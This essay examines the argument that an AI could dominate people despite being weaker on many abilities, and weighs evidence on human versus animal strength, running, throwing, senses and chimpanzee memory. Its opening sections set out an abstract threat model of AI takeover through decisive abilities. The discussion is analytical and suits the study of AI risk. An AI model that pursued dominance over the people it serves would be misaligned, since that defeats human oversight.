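# Human dominance over other species despite weaker bodies, duller senses and some lost memory contests

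## The argument and what it needs to be true

Humans control the fate of most other large animals. They decide which forests stay standing, which herds grow and which predators may live near a town, and the animals can do little to change the outcome. Yet many of those animals are stronger or faster than any person, or have a better sense of smell, and a chimpanzee has beaten students at a memory task. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), several writers have inferred from this that an AI might likewise gain control over people while remaining worse than them at many things.

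The observation about humans is ancient. Plato's *Protagoras* retells a myth in which Epimetheus gives all the natural equipment to the other animals, leaving humans naked and unarmed until Prometheus steals fire and the practical arts for them. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called man the most dominant animal that had ever appeared on earth and credited this to man's intellect and social habits.

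Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the observation to machines in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He describes a long war between predators with teeth and claws and prey with shells, horns and venom, in which every weapon met a defence and no species ever won. Then came humans, soft creatures with none of this equipment. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, their bodies could not secrete the steel they needed to cut stone, and they could not get nearly hot enough to melt metal. An observer would have dismissed them, yet their descendants left footprints on the Moon. Yudkowsky is arguing against the belief that an AI can do nothing of interest over the internet until somebody builds it a robot body.

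The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to a magazine-style annual question, that humanity owes its position to the ingenuity of its brains, not to especially strong muscles or sharp teeth. The summary of his 2014 book of the same name adds that, as a result, the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that human fate could come to depend in the same way on a machine.

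### The steps

Written out, the argument has two claims of fact and two inferences.

1. Humans dominate most other large species.
2. Humans are inferior to those species on many dimensions.
3. So dominance needs superiority on only a few dimensions.
4. So an AI need not surpass people at everything in order to dominate them.

A *dimension* here is one ability on which two species or systems can be compared, such as sprint speed, smell or planning. *Dominance* is the power to decide what happens to another species or group when interests conflict, however that species or group responds. A leopard can kill a chimpanzee, but leopards do not dominate chimpanzees in this sense, because they do not decide where chimpanzees may live or how many there will be. The research group AI Impacts uses a similar test in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk.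 It argues that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way.

Steps 1 and 2 support a weaker conclusion than a quick reading of step 3 suggests. If both are true, dominance does not require superiority on every dimension, since one species dominates without it. But this doesn't show that superiority on a few dimensions is always enough, or that any few will do. As AI Impacts points out, a pocket calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but dominates nobody. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists the calculator example among arguments that hardly merit refutation. He is right that harmless calculators do not prove future AI systems harmless, but the example shows that step 3 is incomplete until somebody specifies which dimensions matter.

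The missing idea is that of a *decisive dimension*, an ability whose superiority settles who dominates even when the holder is inferior on others. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, builds something close to it into his definition of a dangerous system. "Advanced capability", for Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, means outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that confer great power in today's world, and he names scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Nothing in that definition requires the system to be good at the rest. (Kaj Sotala's "crucial capability", an ability that could by itself give an AI enough power to cause a catastrophe, belongs to the same family.)

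Step 4 is also modest. It undercuts only the idea that people are safe as long as they remain better at something. It does not give a probability that an AI will dominate anyone, or show that an AI would want to. It also applies a lesson about humans and animals to AI systems and humans, and the two cases differ. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems. He finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight".

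### Why the argument is needed at all

Steps 2 and 3 would be unnecessary if intelligence were a single quantity, like height, because we could just ask who had more of it. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, denies that it is a single quantity, and concludes in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Machines also exceed people on certain dimensions, he writes, but no one machine will do everything better.

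Russell answers Kelly with a short version of the argument above. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell writes that this is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive because humans allow it. He mentions the possible reply that a machine might one day outperform humans on all the relevant dimensions at once, but says he does not need so strong an assumption.

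Kelly's premise has held up better than his conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) agree with him that intelligence has no single scale. Someone could weight the tasks and compute a score of, say, 3.56, but another model about as plausible would give a very different result. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one domain. But they add that failing at an obvious task does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. So one can reject the single scale and still ask who would prevail in a conflict.

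A *capability profile* replaces the scale. It lists the level that a species or system reaches on each dimension. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes how to draw one for an AI system. The system and a representative sample of adults are given the same tasks, which cover ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The profile records the share of people the system beats on each faculty. A profile far above the human level on some dimensions and below it on others is *uneven*, or jagged. Human profiles also look uneven when compared with a dog's sense of smell or a squirrel's memory for acorns.

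Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the problem of many skills in two ways in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if one sibling is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that the two are equal. They also write that what matters in the end is whether AI systems surpass humans on skills "of immense practical importance". The comparison between humans and other animals supports only the test of importance, because a wolf beats a human at a good many things and counting them does not help the human much.

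### Getting round a weakness, or failing to

A creature that loses on most dimensions can still prevail, mostly by *conversion*, the use of one ability to make up for the lack of another. Humans can plan, so they make spears and use them in place of claws. In its description of Bostrom's book, Oxford University Press gives the modern examples of bulldozers and knives, products of human brains that are stronger and sharper than any animal's muscles or teeth. A *borrowed ability* is one obtained by using another creature, person or machine that has it. A hunter who follows a dog uses its sense of smell without having to invent a device that detects scent.

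Borrowed abilities make profiles harder to draw, because it is unclear whether a system's score should include what it does with its tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Counting tools seems right for questions of dominance, because a rifle gives a hunter the same power over a deer whether or not it counts as part of the hunter. But a borrower depends on whoever lends the ability, and a lender who understands what is happening may withdraw it.

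A *weakest link* works against conversion and borrowing. It is a step or ability so necessary that failure there ruins the whole, however good the rest is. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which also grades AI systems on ten mental domains, compares an artificial mind to an engine and argues that its weakest components ultimately constrain it. The paper recognises conversion, which it calls "capability contortions", but mainly as something that misleads observers into thinking a system has broad abilities when it doesn't.

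Whether strengths make up for weaknesses can depend on how the scores are combined. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took the paper's ten domain scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, and combined them by different rules. The ordinary average, which lets a high score cancel a low one, gave 58 percent. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would make the result zero. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and Fourati replaced that score with one millionth before combining the scores. The geometric mean was then 16 percent, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, rounded to 0. The results differ because each rule gives a different weight to very low scores. The strictest rule counts only the minimum, so any dimension could be the weakest link that determines the result.

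### An illustration with invented numbers

Two imaginary species with made-up scores can illustrate how conversion works. Species A has strength 2, speed 3 and planning 10. Species B has strength 8, speed 9 and planning 3. In this example, tools let each species add some fraction of its planning score to its strength and to its speed.

| | Species A | Species B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three scores | 15 | 20 | B |
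| Product | 60 | 216 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | B |
| Strength and speed, all of planning added | 12 and 13 | 11 and 12 | A |
| Strength and speed, half of planning added | 7 and 8 | 9.5 and 10.5 | B |

In the first three rows, B looks stronger under both the lenient and strict rules. A comes out ahead with full conversion, but B leads again with half conversion, even though A's superiority in planning is the same throughout. So superiority on one dimension is not enough by itself, and the argument depends on the rate of conversion.

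If both convert at a rate *r*, A's strength with tools is 2 + 10*r* and B's is 8 + 3*r*, so A leads once 7*r* exceeds 6, that is, once *r* passes 6/7, or about 0.86. The threshold for speed is the same because A trails by 6 there too. In general, A must convert at a rate greater than its bodily deficit divided by its lead in planning, so a bigger lead makes up for poorer conversion. With a planning score of 20, A would need a rate above only 6/17, or about 0.35. If B has no hands and makes no tools, A with its original score of 10 overtakes it at any rate above 0.6.

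The effects of real tools do not add up so neatly, and a simple sum hides a species' weakest point. Suppose both species are also scored on a fourth dimension, resistance to some disease, and A scores 0. If A's planners have found no remedy, an epidemic would wipe out A despite its spears.

The conversion rate also changes over time. Yudkowsky's soft creature began without hammers, tongs or mines, and had to make tools to make better tools. A comment under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post on the same analogy, quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their later rise apparently came from culture, not better brains. If he is right, A's planning score hardly moved while its conversion rate climbed from near zero. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk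 case* (2022), likewise credits human power mainly to knowledge that people share and accumulate. If so, "planning" in the toy example refers to something that belongs to whole societies.

### Three replies

A critic can deny or weaken step 2 by arguing that human inferiority is exaggerated. Humans have physical talents, such as throwing and long-distance running, and a memory contest won by one trained ape may be poor evidence about apes and people in general. If humans were never badly outmatched, their success does not show that a badly outmatched creature can win. In the toy example, this means raising A's 2 and 3 until conversion makes little difference. Measurements of bodies and senses, and a closer look at the memory contest, can settle much of this.

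Other critics accept that humans are inferior in these ways but argue that they are far ahead in the abilities that matter. On this view, the human case shows that a species needs such a lead to dominate. Individual reasoning, social learning and language have all been proposed as candidates for these abilities. This reply does not refute step 4 but makes it less alarming, because an AI would need a large lead in the same abilities, and high scores elsewhere would not be enough. Studies that give young children and apes the same tasks bear directly on this reply.

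The remaining reply is that superior minds often fail to dominate. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them in any sense. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but, as Carlsmith remarks, have never controlled the fate of mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that lions and leopards kill chimpanzees fairly often, and objects that the usual analogy rests on a sample of one. It suggests that humans crossed some qualitative divide that other clever animals did not, and leaves open whether a similar divide lies between people and future AI systems.

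A comment under the same post describes a contest in which cleverness does not help. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one driver has visibly made it impossible for themselves to swerve, a rational opponent's best response is to swerve and lose. Dominance, as defined above, has to hold whatever the weaker side does, even if it is too stubborn or too simple to give in.

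## Strength, running and the senses: how far humans are outmatched

Some measurements support critics who doubt that humans were ever badly outmatched. Apes are stronger than people, but by much less than their reputation suggests. People also throw better than any other animal and run long distances better than most. Other gaps are as wide as people believe, especially in sprint speed.

### Strength

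In 1926 J. E. Bauman reported that chimpanzees had stronger muscles than members of a college football team. Early studies suggested that a chimpanzee was three to four times as strong as a man, after adjusting for body mass. In *The evolution of human fatigue resistance*, Marino, Sibson and Lieberman (2022) advise scepticism about those figures, because the methods had problems and nobody replicated the results. In 1943 G. Finch found no difference in absolute strength between chimpanzees and humans, but Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025) point out in *A Comparison of the Force-Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers* that his chimpanzees were still stronger for their weight.

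Finch's two results are compatible. If a 50-kilogram chimpanzee can pull 1.5 times as much per kilogram of body weight as a 75-kilogram man, both can pull the same load, since 1.5 × 50 = 75. Experimenters could therefore correctly report either that the two are equally strong or that the chimpanzee is 1.5 times as strong, depending on whether they adjust for body weight.

In *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution*, O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017) reviewed the earlier tests and put chimpanzees' average advantage over humans at about 1.5 times for a given body mass. The published estimates varied widely, and the team had to allow for differences between subjects and procedures before calculating an average, according to *Chimpanzee ‘Super Strength’ and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution*, a news release from Umberger's university, UMass Amherst.

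Some tests show a bigger gap. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* describes a task in which 42 people, 5 chimpanzees and 6 macaques pulled adjustable weights. The people, who included university basketball players and professional mountain climbers, pulled only about half as much as the other primates. But *Jocks versus Geeks*, a commentary on the study, lists serious limitations. The animals worked for food and may have tried harder, the apparatus may have given each species different leverage, and apes carry more of their muscle in their arms. Given these uncertainties and the sample of only five chimpanzees, the result is a weak reason to abandon the average of 1.5.

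To find out where the advantage comes from, O'Neill's team isolated single fibres, the cells that make up a muscle. They measured the greatest force a fibre exerts when held at a fixed length and the greatest speed at which it shortens. Chimpanzee and human fibres of the same type were very similar, which ruled out the old idea that ape muscle is made of better material.

The difference lay in the mix of fibres. About 67 percent of the fibres in chimpanzee muscle were fast-twitch, roughly twice the human share. Fast-twitch fibres are more powerful than slow-twitch ones but tire sooner. Chimpanzee fibres are also longer, so they can shorten faster. The team put the force, speed, mix and length of the fibres into computer models of a chimpanzee muscle and a human muscle of similar size. The chimpanzee model produced 1.35 times as much force and power in movement.

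A rough calculation shows how much the mix of fibres alone can affect a muscle's power. Degens and colleagues put the power of a fast fibre at about four times that of a slow fibre of the same volume. If a fast fibre counts as 4 units and a slow one as 1, a muscle that is two-thirds fast fibres averages (4 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 3 units, and one that is one-third fast fibres averages (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2, a ratio of 1.5. This calculation is cruder than the simulation because it ignores the different speeds at which fast and slow fibres reach peak power, but it gives a similar ratio without assuming that ape fibres are superior.

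In return, humans get endurance. As Marino and colleagues explain, slow fibres contain more mitochondria, which use oxygen to supply energy, and more myoglobin, which stores oxygen in the muscle. Space in a muscle is limited, so a larger share of slow fibres leaves less room for fast ones. This trade-off is hard to see in a mixed group of athletes, because some people are better at everything. An analysis of 600 world-class decathletes found at first that those who did well in one event tended to do well in the others. Among athletes of similar overall standing, however, those who excelled at the 100 metres, the shot put and the long jump did worse in the 1,500 metres.

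Newer work on gorillas suggests that human muscle is unusual compared with that of African apes. Queeno, Reiser and colleagues (2023), in *Human and African ape myosin heavy chain content*, examined 35 hip and leg muscles from a western gorilla and combined the results with similar data from chimpanzees. Humans had a much larger share of slow fibres than the African apes, by an average of 31 percent. Sedentary living does not explain the difference, since across studies of 2,033 people, exercise, bed rest, immobilisation and spaceflight changed the share of slow fibres by between −9.3 and +2.3 percent. The gorilla data come from a single animal, but it would have to be highly atypical to account for a gap of that size.

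Degens and colleagues compared 49 muscle fibres from bonobos, the chimpanzee's close relatives, with 85 from young men. The bonobo fibres exerted less force for their thickness and had a lower top speed. All muscle fibres lose force as they shorten faster, but the bonobo fibres lost it more gradually. This offset the other two differences, so power for a given volume was about the same in the two species. The mix of fibres is therefore again the likely explanation of ape strength, if bonobos have the same mix as chimpanzees, which the paper assumes. All the bonobo fibres came from one old female that had died of heart failure, but this is less worrying because the results agree with those from chimpanzees.

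An ape is perhaps a third to a half stronger than a person of the same weight. A buffalo or an elephant weighs many times more than a person, so strength relative to body mass is a poor measure of the danger to someone facing one.

### Running

An elite human sprinter reaches about 10 metres per second and can hold that speed for about 20 seconds. A Thomson's gazelle can reach 26.5 metres per second and a cheetah 29, according to Morin and Winterhalder (2024), in *Ethnography and ethnohistory support the efficiency of hunting through endurance running*. The cheetah is almost three times as fast as the elite sprinter.

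Humans compare better over long distances. In *Endurance running and the evolution of Homo*, Bramble and Lieberman (2004) challenged the usual view that running had played no major role in human evolution. They judged humans to be poor sprinters but remarkably good at sustained running, and used fossil skeletons to date this ability to about 2 million years ago. In *The evolution of endurance running and the tyranny of ethnography*, Lieberman, Bramble and colleagues (2007) went further and claimed that human endurance matches or exceeds that of mammals built for running, including dogs and horses.

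Much of the advantage comes from cooling. Marathon runners can sweat up to 3.7 litres an hour, Morin and Winterhalder report, and humans have ten times the sweat gland density of chimpanzees. Sweat also evaporates better from nearly bare skin than from wet fur. Most other mammals rely on less effective methods such as panting, which Lieberman and colleagues say a mammal cannot do while galloping. Such an animal can trot a very long way without overheating, but a pursuer who keeps forcing it to gallop in hot weather can make it overheat and collapse.

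In *persistence hunting*, people run an animal to exhaustion. *Persistence Hunting by Modern Hunter Gatherers* (Liebenberg, 2006) describes hunts that take place during the hottest part of the day and depend on the runner's ability to sweat and to track. The animal sprints out of sight, then stops to rest or find shade. The hunter tracks it down, and it sprints away again. Each time, it lets the hunter come closer before it flees, until it can hardly move. In one hunt in Botswana, which Morin and Winterhalder cite, a San hunter named Karoha ran 25.1 kilometres after a kudu, a large antelope, and killed it only 1.5 kilometres from where he had started. Some hoofed animals flee in an arc, and a hunter who knows this can cut across it.

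One objection to the theory was that running wastes energy. Morin and Winterhalder answered it with a simple formula for the hunter's rate of return:

(energy in the meat − energy spent on the pursuit) / hours spent on the pursuit

They applied it to the gemsbok, another large antelope, which in their example yields roughly 120,000 kilocalories. A hunter who walks 8 kilometres at 4 kilometres an hour takes 2 hours, burns about 470 kilocalories and gains 59,930 kilocalories per hour. A hunter who runs twice as far at 10 kilometres an hour takes 1.6 hours, burns about 1,100 kilocalories and gains 74,515 per hour. The extra energy used in running is tiny compared with the food value of a large animal, so the time saved matters far more. Both figures assume the hunt succeeds.

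Only about half of the hunts that Liebenberg documented succeeded, but Lieberman and colleagues calculate that these hunts still brought in about 70 percent more meat per day than hunting with a bow.

Researchers dispute how common such hunts were. Morin and Winterhalder searched historical and ethnographic texts and found 391 descriptions from around the world, most of them from before the twentieth century. Nearly a third involved snow, where hunters on snowshoes or skis ran down animals that sank in. Their strongest evidence comes from surveys in western North America in the 1930s and 1940s, in which ethnographers asked Native American elders about a fixed list of customs in their parents' and grandparents' time. Of the 141 societies surveyed, 114 had hunted in this way. Because the ethnographers also recorded which customs a society lacked, these results are less likely to reflect a search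 for picturesque stories.

Outside that region the evidence is thinner. *Extensive locomotor versatility across a global sample of hunter–gatherer societies* reports persistence hunting in 35 percent of the societies known to run when getting food. The Hadza of Tanzania do not practise it, and Lieberman and colleagues concede that the Bushmen of the Kalahari rarely do. They attribute this to the bow, the hunting dog and other inventions that made such effort unnecessary. *The fitness costs and benefits of hunter-gatherer locomotor engagement* gives another reason why it is rare. An average persistence hunt uses 25.5 megajoules a day over about two days, while Hadza men use 8 to 14 megajoules on an ordinary day. A large kill provides many times the energy spent, but the hunter still has to recover before trying again. Pattison (2024), in *Born to run*, reports that some sceptics still doubt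 that such hunting was ever common.

The dispute matters less for comparing abilities than for explaining why human legs and sweat glands evolved, because even an occasional hunt shows that a person can outlast an antelope. The harder problem for the comparison is that these hunts also depend on knowledge and sometimes equipment. The hunter has to read tracks, guess where the animal will look for water and sometimes steer it towards camp, and may carry water or wear snowshoes. Part of what looks like endurance is therefore knowledge making up for the runner's lack of speed.

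### Throwing

No other animal throws as well as humans. Professional baseball pitchers throw at more than 90 miles an hour, while an adult male chimpanzee trained to throw manages about 20, according to Harvard University's *The Evolution of Throwing* (2013). Even boys and girls of 12 and 13 in youth leagues throw at 60 to 70. Because a ball's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, a pitcher who throws 4.5 times as fast as a chimpanzee gives the same ball about 20 times the energy. Apes also aim poorly. According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, great apes usually throw underarm and over short distances.

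Strength cannot explain this, since chimpanzees are stronger than humans for their size. To find the cause, Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues filmed 20 experienced throwers with cameras that tracked markers on the arm and torso (*Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing*). Each threw baseballs at a target 10 metres away. The team then used the recorded movements to calculate the forces and energy at each joint.

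The crucial movement in a throw is a twist of the upper arm that can exceed 9,000 degrees per second, the fastest motion the human body makes. The muscles that rotate the shoulder can supply at most half of the power for it. Roach and colleagues propose that the rest comes from energy stored and released as in a catapult. As the thrower steps forward and turns the torso, the bent arm lags behind and rotates backwards, well past where its own muscles could take it. This stretches the tendons and ligaments around the shoulder, which then recoil and whip the arm forward. They calculate that the stored energy accounts for about 54 percent of the work done in that final rotation, assuming that the tissues return 90 percent of the energy they absorb.

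Researchers tested the idea by having the throwers wear a brace that limited how far the arm could rotate backwards. The shoulder then absorbed 39 percent less energy while the arm was cocked, and the ball flew 8 percent more slowly. That drop in speed is small for a mechanism that is supposed to supply half the work, but the brace only restricted the movement. Chimpanzees' short, stiff waists and upward-pointing shoulders would make the full movement difficult for them.

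The waist, shoulder and upper arm features needed to throw well first appear together in the fossil record in *Homo erectus*, nearly 2 million years ago. Roach and colleagues infer that throwing helped early humans to hunt. Lieberman, who also worked on this study, gave reasons in an earlier paper on running for caution about what a thrown weapon could do. Recent hunters threw their spears from an average of only 7.8 metres, mostly at animals that dogs or traps had already stopped. Their spears also had sharp tips, and a plain wooden spear does much less damage. Early humans may therefore have been able to throw well long before they had very dangerous weapons.

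### Smell and sight

The belief that humans have a poor sense of smell owes little to experiments. McGann (2017), in *Poor human olfaction is a 19th-century myth*, traced it to the anatomist Paul Broca, who classed humans as "nonsmellers" without testing anyone's sense of smell. Broca based this on brain anatomy, because he believed that the enlarged human frontal lobe had given people free will at the expense of the brain regions that process smell.

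McGann found no anatomical reason to think that humans have a worse sense of smell than other mammals. In an interview for GBH's *Why your sense of smell is better than you might think* (2017), he said that in many experiments human smell was close to that of a rat, a mouse or a dog. Species have different receptor molecules in their noses and are therefore best at detecting different odours, so how they rank depends on which odours are tested.

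This leaves no grounds for saying that humans are bad at smelling in general, but a person still can't replace a bloodhound. Scientific American's *The Human Nose Knows More Than We Think* observes that police officers do not follow a fugitive through the woods with their noses to the ground. Following a faint trail for hours is a different ability from detecting an odour in a laboratory, and it also requires speed, patience and a nose at the right height.

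Eyesight is easier to measure. Researchers show an animal black and white stripes and make them finer until it can no longer tell them from plain grey. They express the limit in *cycles per degree*, the number of black-and-white stripe pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. A degree is about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length.

Human visual acuity reaches about 60 cycles per degree. Caves, Brandley and Johnsen (2018) compared measurements across the animal kingdom in *Visual Acuity and the Evolution of Signals* and concluded that most animals see much less sharply than humans. Duke Today (2018), their university's news service, gives figures of 140 for Australia's wedge-tailed eagle and fewer than 30 for most birds. People can make out four to seven times as much detail as dogs and cats, and more than a hundred times as much as a mouse or a fruit fly. The sharpest-eyed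 fish reaches about half the human level.

At a distance of one kilometre, one degree of the visual field spans about 17.5 metres. A person with a limit of 60 cycles per degree can therefore just separate stripes that repeat every 29 centimetres, and the eagle can separate stripes that repeat every 12.5 centimetres. A cat, whose limit is 10 according to Live Science's *How Would the 'Mona Lisa' Look to an Eagle*, needs stripes that repeat every 1.75 metres.

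How much sharper an eagle's sight is than a human's depends on which eagle and which person are compared. BioNumbers' *Shape of the foveal pit and maximal visual acuity*, which draws on a review of bird eyes, gives ranges of 33 to 73 cycles per degree for humans, 100 to 142 for several eagles and 89 to 135 for vultures. An eagle's acuity could therefore be about 1.4 to 4.3 times a human's. According to the same review, large birds of prey that hunt by day are the only animals known to see finer detail than humans. Their acuity is far higher than the typical bird's. Brandley and Caves, in *Visual acuity in birds*, collected measurements for 88 species and found a median of about 10 cycles per degree, the same as the cat's.

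Chimpanzees, however, see about as sharply as people do, and Veilleux and Kirk (2014), in *Visual Acuity in Mammals*, give a range of 30 to 64 cycles per degree for monkeys and apes that are active by day. Acuity is also only one part of seeing. A cat hunting at dusk needs fine detail much less than it needs eyes that work in dim light, where human eyes work badly.

A simple telescope that magnifies 2.3 times closes the gap with the eagle by raising the limit of human vision from 60 cycles per degree to about 140. Ordinary eight-power binoculars would in principle raise it to 480, though shaking hands and imperfect lenses reduce the gain somewhat. Instruments have mostly not replaced police dogs.

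### The dog's nose

Humans can use other animals' keener senses. A detection dog can smell a hidden explosive that its handler cannot, though it does not know what an explosive is or why people care about it. The handler needs the dog to respond reliably to the odour with a signal people can see, such as sitting down.

The trainer pairs the odour with food or play until the dog searches for it and gives a signal when it finds it. During a search, the handler decides where to look and stops the dog from chasing rabbits. The handler also has to avoid giving hints, because a dog that has learned to please its handler may give the signal where the handler expects it to.

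The handler also has trouble telling when the dog has missed something. If the dog sits beside a suitcase, somebody can open it and check, but nobody opens the suitcases it walks past. The usual solution is to hide samples in known places and count how many the dog misses. People can therefore test an ability they lack, but only by arranging cases where they already know the right answer.

Handlers still depend on a search dog's cooperation, because they cannot take over when a tired, ill or bored dog stops searching. This seldom gives the dog any power over people, since they control its food, its breeding and most of its day. The dog also cannot know how much people value its sense of smell, so it never withholds its work to get better treatment.

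People have used dogs for more than their sense of smell. Lieberman and colleagues mention hunters who use spears to kill animals that dogs have already brought to a stop. Liebenberg suggests that running prey to exhaustion may have been one of the most efficient ways to hunt before people had dogs. If so, people partly gave up running down prey because dogs could do it for them. People's own skill can then decline, which does no harm as long as the dogs stay healthy and willing.

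### The gaps side by side

| Dimension | Best animal measured | Human level | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint speed | Cheetah, 29 metres per second | About 10 metres per second (elite sprinter) | Large: animal about 2.9 times as fast |
| Strength for body mass | Chimpanzee | Lower | Small: animal about 1.5 times as strong in tests, 1.35 times in simulated muscle |
| Sharpness of sight | Wedge-tailed eagle, 140 cycles per degree | About 60 cycles per degree | Moderate: animal about 2.3 times as sharp, but humans beat cats and dogs four to seven times over |
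| Sense of smell | Depends on the odour | Comparable to dogs and rodents in many experiments | Small or unclear for detecting odours; dogs keep the lead in following trails |
| Long-distance running in heat | Dogs and horses | As good or better, on the account of Lieberman and colleagues | Reversed, though by how much is uncertain |
| Throwing speed | Trained chimpanzee, about 20 miles per hour | More than 90 miles per hour (professional pitcher) | Reversed: human about 4.5 times as fast |

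Almost every row of the table compares people with a different animal, chosen because it excels at that ability, so people look worse than they would against any single animal. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same weight, but it sees no more sharply, tires sooner and throws far more slowly. An eagle has better eyesight and is faster, but it would lose to a person at everything else in the table.

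It also leaves out some of the worst human deficits. People have no claws, horns or armour, their bite is weak, and they weigh a small fraction of what an elephant does. These deficits are large and obvious without laboratory tests, and they are what matter to an unarmed person at close quarters. Humans are still inferior in many ways, but in fewer than folklore suggests.

Correcting the list greatly lowers the conversion rate needed for strength but barely changes the rate needed for speed. In the invented example of species A and B, B was four times as strong as A and three times as fast, and A had to convert its planning at a rate of about 0.86 to catch up on either. If B is only 1.5 times as strong, as a chimpanzee is compared with a human, A's strength rises from 2 to about 5.3 and the rate it needs falls to about 0.38. If B is 2.9 times as fast, as a cheetah is, A's speed is still only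 about 3.1 and the rate it needs is 0.84. A little ingenuity would therefore be enough to match an ape's strength, but a hunter on foot still needs a snare, a dog, a good throw or very hot weather to get a gazelle.

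## A chimpanzee that beat students at a memory task

The human deficits described so far are almost all bodily or sensory, but Russell remarks that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. This would answer a critic who argued that we can learn nothing from human success about a creature with gaps in its mental abilities, because people beat other animals at every kind of thinking. The evidence for Russell's claim comes mainly from Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee in Japan.

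### The experiment

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes tests on six chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. Working memory holds information for a short time while someone uses it. The animals were three mothers, each with one of her offspring. Ayumu's mother, Ai, had learned years earlier to label sets of objects with the right numeral, but the other five had never worked with numerals.

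Training began in 2004, when the young chimpanzees were about four. Each animal had to touch numerals scattered randomly on a touchscreen in ascending order to earn a bit of apple or raisin. It started with 1 and 2, and the trainers added another numeral each time it mastered the current set. The chimpanzees new to the task needed between 551 and 944 sessions, usually of 50 trials each, to learn the sequence from 1 to 9. They also learned to order sets with gaps, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9.

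When the young chimpanzees were about five, the researchers added a memory test, the *masking task*. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the others, and it had to touch the squares in the right order. Guessing hardly helps, because only one of the 120 possible orders is correct for five numerals, and only one of 362,880 for nine. Ayumu worked his way up to all nine numerals, and the other two young chimpanzees reached seven and six. Their mothers got no further than four, although they had trained just as much and ordered visible numerals just as well.

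In the masking task, a chimpanzee could study the screen for as long as it liked before the first touch. To compare chimpanzees with people, Inoue and Matsuzawa fixed the viewing time. Five numerals appeared and then turned into squares, whether or not anyone had touched them. The longest exposure, 650 milliseconds, matched the average time before the first touch in the masking task with five numerals. The shortest, 210 milliseconds, is about as long as one eye movement takes, so nobody could look from one numeral to the next. Only Ayumu, Ai and nine university students took this test.

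| Exposure | Ayumu | Ai | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 milliseconds | About 80 percent correct | Below the students' average | About 80 percent |
| 430 milliseconds | No significant change | Below the students' average | Significantly below Ayumu |
| 210 milliseconds | About 79 percent | Between 20 and 40 percent | About 40 percent |

*Primate memory showdown*, from Science News Explores, gives the percentages for Ayumu and the students at the longest and shortest exposures, but the more exact figure of 79 comes from a later critique of the experiment. Ayumu and the students were equally accurate when they had time to look around. As the exposure got shorter, the students' accuracy fell by half while Ayumu's stayed the same. The students were also slower than all three young chimpanzees in the masking task.

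Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Their results for Ai complicate this, because she did worse than students who had never seen the task, even though she was the best of the mothers and had by far the longest experience with numerals.

### Matsuzawa's explanation

Tetsuro Matsuzawa, who led the research, thinks humans lost this kind of memory as they gained language. He believes the brain's capacity was limited, so human ancestors could acquire language only by giving up some of this memory. According to VOA, he told a scientific meeting that people are worse than chimpanzees at memorising things at a glance but can perceive the meaning of what they see. He has also suggested that chimpanzees kept the skill because they regularly fight neighbouring groups, and a chimpanzee in a fight has to track several attackers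 at once and judge which is the most dangerous.

The 2007 paper likened Ayumu's performance to *eidetic imagery*, the ability to retain a detailed image of a complex scene after it disappears. Some children have this ability, and it usually fades as they grow up. A similar decline in chimpanzees would explain why the young ones outdid their mothers. But the contest matched a young chimpanzee against adult people, so if this sort of memory fades with age in both species, some of Ayumu's lead over the students came from his youth.

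Matsuzawa also proposed a related idea that is easier to test. He suggested that people have many associations with numerals, and that these interfere with remembering positions. If so, people should do better with symbols that mean nothing to them. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan had about 170 volunteers play an online version of the task with numerals, letters, shades of colour, arrows or arbitrary shapes. The players got about 10 percent fewer symbols right per trial with the alternatives than with numerals, and nobody did significantly better with any of the alternatives. The result doesn't support the idea that meaning interferes, though numerals are more familiar than arbitrary shapes, which may have hidden a small benefit.

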